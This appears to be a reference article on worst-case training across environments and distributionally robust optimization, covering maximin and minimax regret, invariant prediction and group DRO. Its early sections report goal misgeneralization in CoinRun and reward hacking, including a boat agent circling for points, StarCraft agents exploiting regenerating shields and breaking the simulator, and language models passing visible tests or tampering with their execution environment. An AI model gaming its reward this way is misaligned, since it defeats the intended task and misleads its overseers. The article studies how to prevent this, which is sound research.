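# Training against the worst of several environments to block environment-specific exploits

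## Exploits that depend on the training environment

Worst-case training over many environments is a family of machine learning methods that train or select systems by how they perform in whichever environment they handle worst, rather than by their average score. One purpose is reliability. A robot trained in a simulator, for example, should still work when the floor is more slippery than it was in the simulator. AI safety researchers also want to use these methods against behaviour that scores well only because of an accidental feature of the training environment. Trial-and-error learning reinforces such behaviour because it reinforces whatever scores well. If the system is also put in an environment without that feature, and its score there counts heavily, the behaviour should no longer be reinforced.

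Most of this research belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called the *reward* in response, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. The *return* is the total reward over one run, though many definitions discount later rewards so that they count for a little less. The *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, usually a neural network, and a policy in action is usually called an "agent". An *environment* is one fully specified setting in which a policy runs and collects rewards, such as a maze with its walls and cheese in specific places. Researchers who work on automatically generated tasks call this a *level*.

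Any set of training environments has *incidental features*, which correlate with success there but are not part of the intended task. An *environment-specific exploit* is behaviour that scores well only because of such a feature or a flaw in those environments.

### A coin that never moved

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure generalization. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin, which is the only source of reward. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. A program generates as many different levels as researchers want, but it always puts the coin at the far right.

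In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 game levels for 200 million time steps, with a coin worth 10 points always next to the right-hand wall. They then placed the coin at random reachable spots and let the agent play without further training. It still got past the enemies and obstacles competently, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

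During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had called for the same moves. Going right was a *proxy goal*, one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. "Go to the wall" would have fitted the training levels just as well, so the researchers tested for it by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much return is still to come, gave its highest estimates for positions right beside the wall, and hardly changed them when a coin was in view. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different proxies for getting the coin.

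The agent mostly ignored the coin, and most of the coins it collected lay in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right. They suspect that the trained agent did better because it was better at dodging, but their comparison cannot settle that because the random policy does not dodge at all. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran a cleaner control. They made the coin invisible to an agent trained in the usual way, and its rewards barely changed. Langosco and colleagues did find that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent blind to it would have, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

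Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the levels. In this setting, randomizing just 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares helped further. People sometimes slightly overstate this result by saying that 2% prevents the failure. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by scattering coins over the last fifth of the level during training, after which their agent could find coins anywhere in the level.

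The amount of variation needed differs a lot between tasks. Langosco and colleagues first put cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then placed it within a growing region, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training on a fixed mixture needed the relevant feature to vary in about 10% of levels for two of their three maze tasks, and about 1% for the third. It also matters which feature varies, since a hundred thousand CoinRun levels that differed in almost everything else didn't help while the coin stayed in the same place.

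The incidental feature can also be something other than a place, such as the length of an episode. In one of the small grid games of Shah and colleagues, agents had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in 200-step tests after the monsters were gone, but agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. Episode length is a much less obvious thing to vary than a coin's position, which is easy to think of once someone has pointed it out.

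More recent work suggests that these results are not peculiar to a few games. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession, and tested them on 276 pairings of objects. The training did not specify how to choose between two objects. Yet for about 90% of the held-out pairs, a single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences outside training, but it is harder to predict what those preferences will be. Shape mattered more than colour in these mazes, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

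### Three failures, and which of them a new environment exposes

A policy can also fail in a new environment by losing its competence. Shah and colleagues show both this and the CoinRun kind of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot from penalty to penalty. It scored worse than it would have by standing still, even though its past rewards were among its inputs.

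Following the wrong bot, like running past the coin, is *goal misgeneralization*: the policy stays competent in a new environment but acts as if pursuing a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues make this exact by comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a policy takes. On one explanation the policy is an agent maximizing some reward; on the other it is a "device", a fixed mapping from observations to actions with no aim. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths,

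$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

In a small grid world, they could calculate the probability that a policy was an agent. It was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location and 0.0674 for one that wandered at random once off its memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers mostly watch what the policy does and argue about how to interpret it. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. Otherwise they would count the case as a loss of competence.

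In *reward hacking*, by contrast, the reward itself is flawed, and the policy gets a high score without doing the intended task. The classic case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a collection of such anecdotes. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race but rewarded the game's points, which also came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, yet it outscored human players by about 20%. For language models, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies the term to several distinct mechanisms, including passing the visible tests without solving the problem and tampering with the environment in which the code runs.

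A stand-in reward nearly always leaves some room for exploits. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising the expected return under it can never lower the expected return under the true reward. They proved that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a stand-in is unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant and therefore useless as guidance.

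Langosco and colleagues point out a practical difference. A policy that exploits a flawed reward still scores highly on that reward, while a policy with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. This largely decides what a change of environment can expose:

- **Lost competence** shows up as a low score in any environment that is different enough to trigger it.
- **A proxy goal** shows up only in a *distinguishing environment*, one in which pursuing the proxy can cost return under the intended goal. The reward also has to be right there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, and concede that real reward functions may be wrong in just such corner cases.
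- **Reward hacking** shows up if the hack depends on something that changes. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle on a course without the lagoon, or with the targets laid out differently. If the flaw is in the scoring rule and goes wherever the rule goes, the score stays high and a new environment reveals nothing.

A case from the strategy game StarCraft II, also in the collection of Dharna and colleagues, shows how the last condition can fail. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One of the game's races has shields that grow back, and the agents learned to let them recover and then hit them again. Changing the terrain would presumably not have prevented this, because the enemy and the reward rule would have stayed the same. The exploit would have stopped working against an opponent without regenerating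 shields.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose a designer has a set $\Theta$ of environments and writes $V(\pi,\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$. Something has to turn the many scores into a single standard for choosing a policy. The most common choice is the average over some distribution $\Lambda$ of environments:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[V(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

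*Maximin return* makes the lowest score as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta} V(\pi,\theta)$$

*Minimax regret* uses *regret*, the best return any policy could achieve in an environment minus the return this policy gets there, and makes the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\Big]$$

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trace averaging, maximin and minimax regret to rules for deciding under ignorance from Laplace, Wald and Savage respectively, and match them to ways of training. Domain randomization, which draws environments at random, maximizes the average return. Adversarial environment design, in which a second system picks or builds the environments, originally used the minimum return, and Dennis and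 colleagues introduced a version that uses regret. Distributionally robust optimization also takes the worst case, over a collection of data distributions or groups of examples. Researchers usually describe it as minimizing the largest loss, which is maximin return with the sign reversed.

The choice of objective matters most when few environments distinguish the exploit from the intended behaviour. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99 of 100 levels. A policy that always runs right scores 10 in those levels and 0 in the other, for an average of 9.9. A slightly clumsier policy that seeks the coin scores 9.8 in every level, so it has a lower average but a higher minimum. It also has a lower maximum regret if 10 is achievable in every level, at 0.2 compared with 10 for the policy that runs right. Adding a level with an unreachable coin would make both policies' minimum scores 0 but leave their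 maximum regrets unchanged, which is roughly why later methods moved to regret.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that regret cannot distinguish a mediocre result from a harmful one, because it compares performance only with the best possible outcome. They propose also comparing performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. Of two policies with the same regret, one may do better than this baseline and the other worse.

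Both worst-case standards consider only the environments in $\Theta$, which someone has to choose. If the coin moves, running right stops earning reward. But if every environment in $\Theta$ shares a simulator bug or an error in the scoring rule, exploiting it earns reward in all of them, and a policy that does so may pass the worst-case test with an excellent score. Such an exploit is also harder to notice, because its score doesn't drop in any environment in the set. The StarCraft agents are a suggestive example: after the researchers patched the shield exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator. The patch repaired one reward and wasn't worst-case training, so the example is weak evidence about the methods themselves. Still, scoring by the worst case might shift exploits to whatever the training environments have in common instead of removing them.

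## How scoring by the minimum selects a policy

Maximin return is easiest to understand as a game between two players. One chooses a policy $\pi$ to make the return high, and the other, the *adversary*, chooses the environment to make it low. If the adversary moves second, it can pick whichever environment the policy handles worst, so the first player should maximize the maximin objective, which is the policy's return in its worst environment.

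### From an adversary to a set of weights

Now let the adversary spread its choice over a finite set of environments by giving each a weight $\lambda_\theta$, with the weights adding up to 1. Against a policy it has already seen, the adversary gains nothing from this, because a weighted average of several returns can't be lower than the lowest of them:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta} V(\pi,\theta)=\min_{\lambda}\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\lambda_\theta V(\pi,\theta)$$

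The weights start to matter when the adversary has to choose without seeing the policy. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it makes no difference to the result who moves first:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda}\sum_{\theta}\lambda_\theta V(\pi,\theta)=\min_{\lambda}\max_{\pi}\sum_{\theta}\lambda_\theta V(\pi,\theta)$$

They assume finitely many environments, states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed number of steps. The policy may randomize its actions and may base them on everything it has observed so far.

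It follows that for some worst-case weights $\lambda^*$, the maximin policy also has the highest *average* return, though policies that are not maximin may tie with it. Training for the worst case therefore amounts to ordinary training on a different mixture of environments. An environment that supplied 10% of the original data might make up half of the new mixture, and another might have zero weight.

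*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) derives a similar result for prediction. Under some smoothness conditions, a predictor that minimizes the largest error over the training environments is a stationary point of some weighted average of their errors, meaning that no small change to the predictor would reduce that average to first order. It is sometimes practical to find the weights before training. *MixMax* (2024) does this for two common measures of error, for which finding the weights of the worst mixture is a concave problem that can be solved by taking simple uphill steps.

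The adversary could also choose environments where no policy can score, like the level with the unreachable coin, so Kleine Buening and colleagues study regret instead. Arjovsky and colleagues mention a related remedy of subtracting a baseline from each environment's error so that a very noisy environment doesn't dominate training.

The maximin policy has a broader guarantee than a policy from ordinary training. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies the game to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Training on one fixed distribution of partners guarantees the best result only for that distribution, whereas the maximin policy has the best possible worst case over the whole training set.

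### Two features in three environments

Suppose a policy answers yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally common, and its return is the share it gets right. It observes two features. The reliable one points to the right answer 80% of the time in every environment. The incidental one is right 95% of the time in environment A, 90% in B and 10% in C.

| Environment | Share of training | Follow the reliable feature | Follow the incidental feature | Follow the incidental feature in A and B, reverse it in C |
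|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| B | 45% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| **Average** | | 80% | 84.25% | 92.25% |
| **Minimum** | | 80% | 10% | 90% |

The policy that follows the reliable feature has a higher minimum but a lower average than the one that follows the incidental feature. The policy in the last column is set aside for now because it needs to know which environment it is in.

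If C has weight $w$ and A and B share the rest equally, the incidental feature is right $92.5\%-82.5\%\times w$ of the time. This drops below 80% once $w$ passes about 15%, so C's original share of 10% was only slightly too small. When C has half the weight, the incidental feature is right 51% of the time and is nearly useless. If the two features err independently, a policy that can't tell the environments apart can't beat 80% at this weighting, so 80% is the best accuracy it can guarantee.

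The adversary shouldn't put all its weight on C, though. Once C's weight passes about 88%, the best response is to do the opposite of what the incidental feature suggests. That policy is right 90% of the time in C but only 5% of the time in A, so the adversary would move weight back to A. When C's weight is between 15% and 88%, the best response is to follow the reliable feature. Some algorithms for distributionally robust optimization search for such weights during training by repeatedly raising the weight of groups that currently have a high loss.

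As in the coin example, the minimum does not depend on how rare the revealing environment is, as long as there is enough data to measure performance there. Even if the incidental feature had been wrong every time in C, the average would still have favoured it, at 83.25%.

Without C, the minimum also selects the incidental feature, by 90% to 80%. That feature is right at least 90% of the time in every mixture of A and B, so no reweighting can make it unattractive. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found a geometric version of this limit in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (2014). They considered linear predictions where the correct coefficients differ between groups of data, and scored each predictor by how much it explains in its worst group. The best coefficients then lie in the convex hull of the groups' own coefficients, meaning they are a weighted average of them. If a feature's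 coefficient is 0.9 in one group and 0.8 in another, the worst-case solution cannot give it less than 0.8. Adding a group where the coefficient is −0.8 makes a coefficient of zero possible. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) likewise expresses its worst-case predictor as a weighted average of the models for the separate data sources.

The policy in the last column of the table is more troubling. It follows the incidental feature in A and B and does the opposite in C, which is possible if examples from C have a recognizable mark, such as a different background. Its minimum is 90%, so maximin training selects it over the policy that follows the reliable feature, even though it ignores that feature. Reweighting the environments doesn't help, because this policy scores highest in every environment, and therefore under any weights. In a new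 environment that looks like A but where the incidental feature works as it did in C, the policy would be right 10% of the time.

### A feature that shifts by degrees

Incidental features are often useful but imperfect, and a policy can rely on them more or less heavily. A small prediction problem shows how the worst case changes that reliance. Let

$$Y=X+e,\qquad S=Y+d+v.$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X$ and its effect $S$. $S$ is like a precise gauge for $Y$ whose zero point differs from site to site. The noise terms $e$ and $v$ are independent of each other and of $X$, with mean zero and variances $s^2$ and $t^2$. The shift $d$ is constant within an environment, can have any value between $-D$ and $D$, and is not given to the predictor.

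Consider a predictor that puts weight $w$ on $S$ and $1-w$ on $X$. (Weights that don't add up to 1 would only add an error proportional to $X$, and adding a constant would help against shifts in one direction but hurt more against shifts in the other.) Its error is

$$Y-(1-w)X-wS=(1-w)e-w(d+v),$$

so its mean squared error is

$$(1-w)^2s^2+w^2(t^2+d^2).$$

The adversary makes this as large as possible by setting $d$ to $D$ or $-D$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

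$$-2(1-w)s^2+2w(t^2+D^2)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w^*=\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2+D^2}.$$

With $s^2=1$ and $t^2=0.1$, the numbers are:

| Largest shift $D$ | Best weight on $S$ | Worst-case error at that weight | Error at that weight if nothing shifts | Worst-case error if the weight stays at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 7.53 |
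| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

For any finite $D$, the predictor keeps some weight on $S$. Worst-case training over limited shifts therefore reduces a policy's reliance on an incidental feature but doesn't eliminate it. The remaining reliance can still cause large errors outside the range. A predictor trained for shifts of up to 1 has an error of 2.34 when the shift is 3, more than twice the error of a predictor that ignores $S$.

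If the shifts average to zero, averaging over the training environments gives nearly the same formula, with the mean of $d^2$ in place of $D^2$. Suppose 10% of the data come from environments with shifts of $+3$ or $-3$, equally often, and the rest have no shift. The mean of $d^2$ is then 0.9, so averaging gives $S$ a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.10 for the worst case. The adversary puts half its weight on $D$ and half on $-D$, because a predictor could cancel a shift that always went the same way.

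The term $D^2w^2$ has the form of a *ridge penalty*, a standard statistical penalty that discourages large weights. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same equivalence for measurement errors. If independent errors of limited size can affect the inputs, minimizing the worst-case error is the same as ordinary fitting with a ridge penalty.

This result depends on the predictor not knowing $d$. A policy that sees many examples from one environment can estimate $d$ by averaging $S-X$. It can then subtract the shift, return to a weight of 0.91 and achieve an error close to 0.09 in every environment. So a policy with memory may not need a visible mark to tell environments apart, and maximin training would reward it for estimating the shift instead of ignoring $S$.

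### Unlimited shifts leave only causes

As $D$ grows without limit, the weight on $S$ goes to zero and only $X$, the cause of $Y$, remains. Several statisticians have studied this link between causation and worst-case prediction, including Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states it for linear prediction with several inputs $X$, written here as a vector:

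$$\arg\min_b\ \max_{e\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\big[(Y^e-X^e b)^2\big]=\text{the causal coefficients}.$$

Here $e$ labels an environment, and $\mathcal F$ contains all environments that neither act directly on $Y$ nor change the mechanism by which the inputs produce $Y$. They may change the inputs by any amount. In the basic version, the remaining noise in $Y$ is also independent of $Y$'s causes and has the same distribution in every environment, which rules out hidden variables that influence both $Y$ and its causes.

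As in the gauge example, if a predictor puts any weight on an input that doesn't cause $Y$, the adversary can increase the error without limit by shifting that input. The same happens if the predictor gives a real cause the wrong coefficient, because shifting the cause then moves the prediction and $Y$ by different amounts. Only the causal coefficients keep the error bounded. The argument fails for any input that the environments never shift, such as the coin in CoinRun.

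Protecting a predictor against unlimited shifts makes it less accurate when the actual shifts are small. Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden variable that affects both $X$ and $Y$. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1, but ordinary regression gives about 1.66 because $X$ also carries information about the hidden variable. The causal coefficient has a mean squared error of 5 however much $X$ shifts. A coefficient of 2 has an error of 3 when $X$ doesn't shift and 6.24 when it shifts by 1.8. At a shift of 1.8, ordinary regression has an error of 4.66, which is still lower than the causal coefficient's.

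Their method, anchor regression, is meant as a middle ground. It uses a recorded variable, the anchor, that affected the training data from outside, such as the batch in which each measurement was made. They proved that the ordinary regression loss plus a particular penalty exactly equals the worst-case error over shifts up to a chosen size. The proof assumes linear relationships and noise independent of the anchor, and it covers only shifts in directions in which the anchor already moved the training data.

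They also give an example where the hidden variable shifts instead of $X$, and the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift they plot. Worst-case prediction therefore identifies causes only if the adversary can change the inputs but nothing else that affects $Y$.

These results concern $Y$ as the data record it, so a cause of $Y$ may still not be part of the intended task. If a grader gives higher marks to longer answers, length is a cause of the mark, and worst-case training would keep it, as it would any other flaw that all the environments share.

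### Looking for relationships that stay the same

Nobody can train on unlimited shifts, so some researchers have looked for another way to find causes. Their reasoning is that a relationship that changes even slightly between training environments may change more elsewhere. In the earlier example, an answer based on the incidental feature should get 95% confidence in environment A and 90% in B, while an answer based on the reliable feature should get 80% in both. Scoring by the minimum over A and B doesn't take into account that the first confidence level changes between environments and the second stays the same.

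*Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) introduced a method for finding the inputs that cause $Y$. It tests every subset of the inputs to see whether $Y$ depends on that subset in the same way in every environment, then keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. If the environments satisfy the conditions above and the tests are valid, the chance that it selects any input that isn't a cause is at most the chosen error rate, such as 5%. Bühlmann notes that the method is often conservative and needs varied environments to find the causes. It also needs inputs that are meaningful on their own, unlike single pixels of an image.

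Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* for such cases. It learns a representation $\Phi$ of the raw input, such as the features a neural network computes, and a classifier $w$ that uses it. The same classifier must be the best one for that representation in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e,$$

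where $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$. This is hard to solve directly, so their practical version adds a penalty for departures from the constraint.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* tested its method on telling low handwritten digits from high ones in coloured images. 25% of the labels were flipped, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Worst-case training on the two training environments would have favoured colour, because its lowest accuracy there was 80%, compared with 75% for shape. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimization reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, and a model that saw only grey images reached 73.0% in the test.

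Their theory requires many more than two environments. It assumes that $Y$ depends linearly on some hidden causes, with independent noise, and that the observed inputs are a linear scrambling of these causes and other variables. For $d$ input dimensions and a representation of rank $r$, roughly the number of independent directions it keeps, the theorem requires about

$$d-r+\frac dr$$

environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways. With 100 dimensions and a rank of 10, that is about 100 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this pessimistic, since two were often enough in practice, but they could not extend the theorem to nonlinear relationships.

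Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give reasons to expect trouble there. Their model has some features whose relation to the label is constant and $d_e$ environmental features whose relation to it varies. All features are normally distributed, with means that depend on the label, and the learner has unlimited data and knows which environment each example came from. In the linear case, invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor if there are more than $d_e$ environments, apart from degenerate cases. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, and linearly independent means, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the method's constraint and has a lower error than the right one. This is because, with so few environments, some combination of those features has the same optimal weight in all of them, though its optimal weight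 may differ in a new environment.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear result is worse. They construct a predictor that uses only the constant features near the training data and elsewhere behaves like a predictor from ordinary training. With 1,000 environmental features and one choice of the theorem's settings, it matches the ideal predictor on all but about one in 37 trillion training examples, and its penalty is tiny. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it relies on the environmental features for nearly every example. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it. The predictor would also score almost perfectly on the worst training environment, since it behaves correctly in all of them. They conclude that the training environments have to roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ordinary or worst-case training should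 work just as well.

Partial coverage is presumably normal. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) examines it for linear models with additive shifts and finds that invariance-based methods lose much of their advantage when test shifts go in directions absent from training. The loss grows as the shifts get stronger and as a larger share of them is new.

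### What an agent must know to do well under many shifts

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough class of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Someone who could observe the agent's policy under every shift could reconstruct which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for all variables that affect the agent's utility. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to regret when regret is small.

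The proof works by mixing shifts. Suppose the agent prefers decision A under one shift and decision B under another. If its preference flips when the first shift happens 30% of the time and the second 70%, A and B must be equally good at that mixture. This gives an equation for the unknown probabilities, and enough such equations determine the whole model.

The theorem has several strong assumptions:

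- The agent makes a decision that doesn't influence the variables that determine its utility. Classification fits this, but most reinforcement learning doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended.
- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. Otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about them.
- The shifts include all *local interventions* on all the environment's variables, even hidden ones, and all random mixtures of these. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on its own value, for example by fixing it or adding a constant.
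- Each variable has finitely many values, the description of the environment includes all common causes, and the utility function is known and does not change.
- The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones where a variable has no effect on expected utility.

The agent in the theorem also knows which shift has occurred, so it is more like the policy in the last column of the earlier table than the one that follows the reliable feature. The policy in the last column has no regret in any of the three environments, because it accounts for how the incidental feature behaves in each. The policy that follows the reliable feature falls short of the best possible score by 15 percentage points in A and 10 in each of the others. Richens and Everitt point out that coping with *unknown* shifts is harder, so an agent with low regret under those shifts would need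 the same knowledge. But a maximin policy may have high regret in many environments, and then the theorem implies little about what it has learned.

The theorem also concerns an agent's knowledge, not its goals. Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function that depends on the modelled variables, so an agent with a proxy goal could use the same model to pursue the proxy.

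Later work suggests that this kind of result doesn't require worst-case performance. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only low *average* regret over a family of test tasks and allows policies that act at random. In each task, the agent first bets on whether an action will lead to a particular next state at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts or more than $k$ times. One can use these bets to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The average error of the estimate has one part that shrinks with $\sqrt n$ and another proportional to the agent's average regret. This version assumes that the agent fully observes a finite environment with fixed rules, that it can get from any state to any other, and that its actions matter. For partly observed environments, Nayebi proves a weaker result, that the agent's memory must distinguish situations that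 call for different predictions. Even a perfect score on the tests does not in general reveal counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will distinguish situations its tasks never test.

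## Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, applies the worst-case standard to prediction from a fixed collection of data. A model $h$ receives an input $x$, such as a photograph, and predicts its label $y$. The *loss* $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is, and ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all training examples. A model with a good average often does badly on small minorities, as *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) notes, so DRO instead minimizes the highest average loss over a whole set of data distributions:

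$$\min_h\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

The *uncertainty set* $\mathcal Q$ takes the place of the set of environments $\Theta$. Most of the experiments use classifiers instead of agents. This makes incidental features easier to study, because researchers can count the training examples that contradict a feature and measure accuracy on that kind of example.

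### What the adversary may change

One common uncertainty set is a ball of distributions around the training distribution $P$. It contains every $Q$ for which

$$\mathbb E_{P}\Big[f\Big(\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\Big)\Big]\le\delta,$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the densities of $Q$ and $P$, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The left side is called an *f-divergence*. In practice, the adversary gives each training example a weight, the weights average 1, and $\delta$ limits how uneven they can be.

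Reweighting can't give weight to an example that isn't in the data. If the coin is at the end of every training level, no reweighting of those levels will reveal that the agent ignores it. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that a ball based on the *Wasserstein distance* doesn't have this limit. That distance measures how far the examples of one distribution must move to turn it into another, so the ball can include examples that nobody collected. Whether it includes the useful ones depends on how the designer measures movement. Replacing the background of a photograph changes most of its pixels, so a small ball measured in pixels would leave that change out.

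A second kind of uncertainty set contains every subpopulation that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data. The worst of these consists of the examples with the highest losses, and their average loss is the *conditional value at risk*. No group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data can have a higher average loss than this, so nobody has to identify the minority in advance. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) develops a related procedure for subpopulations of a given size, and its models did well on unseen subpopulations in tasks such as predicting wine quality.

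Researchers can also name the groups themselves. The uncertainty set then contains all mixtures of the groups' distributions, and since the worst mixture is always the single worst group, the objective becomes

$$\min_h\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

There is usually one group for each combination of label and incidental feature. If photographs of waterbirds mostly have water in the background, the groups are waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. A model that judges by the background fails in two of these groups. But if all the waterbird photographs also had a watermark, a model could use the watermark and do well in all four.

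Naming groups makes the method useful in classification because it stops the adversary from singling out individual examples. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that when the loss counts mistakes, the worst case over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary average error, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%.

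The earlier example with environments A, B and C shows why. The policy that follows the reliable feature is wrong on 20% of the training examples, and the one that follows the incidental feature is wrong on 15.75%. Suppose the adversary may choose any half of the examples. It includes all of a policy's mistakes and fills the rest with correct answers, which raises the error rates to 40% and 31.5%. If it may choose only a tenth, both policies are wrong on every example chosen. Whatever the size of the subset, the policy that follows the reliable feature never has the lower error. If the adversary must instead choose A, B or C as a whole, that policy has a worst error of 20%, compared with 90% for the other.

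The number of mistakes doesn't change smoothly with the model's parameters, so training minimizes a smoother stand-in loss instead. Hu and colleagues found that this hardly helps. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, DRO over the ball has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. With limited data and a two-way classifier, any point where DRO training converges is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. An adversary free to weight single examples may therefore put its weight on mislabelled ones.

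Their remedy was to give all examples in a group the same weight. On a dataset of letters, with the classes as groups, ordinary training had an average error of 14.3% and a worst-case error over reweighted classes of 36.6%. Training with the ball gave 15.2% and 34.7%, and training with the groups gave 19.3% and 22.5%. Hu and colleagues stress that the user has to supply the groups, for example by sorting data by when or where it was collected.

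### How group DRO trains

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made this practical for large neural networks. Their algorithm, *group DRO*, starts with equal weights $q_g$ on all groups and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random, draw an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$ on that example.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
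3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network slightly to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and $\eta$ is 0.5. After one update for each group, their weights are 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would be 0.02 and 0.98, and the network would learn almost entirely from the second group. Normally the second group's loss falls as the network trains, and once it is below the first group's loss, the second group's weight starts to fall too.

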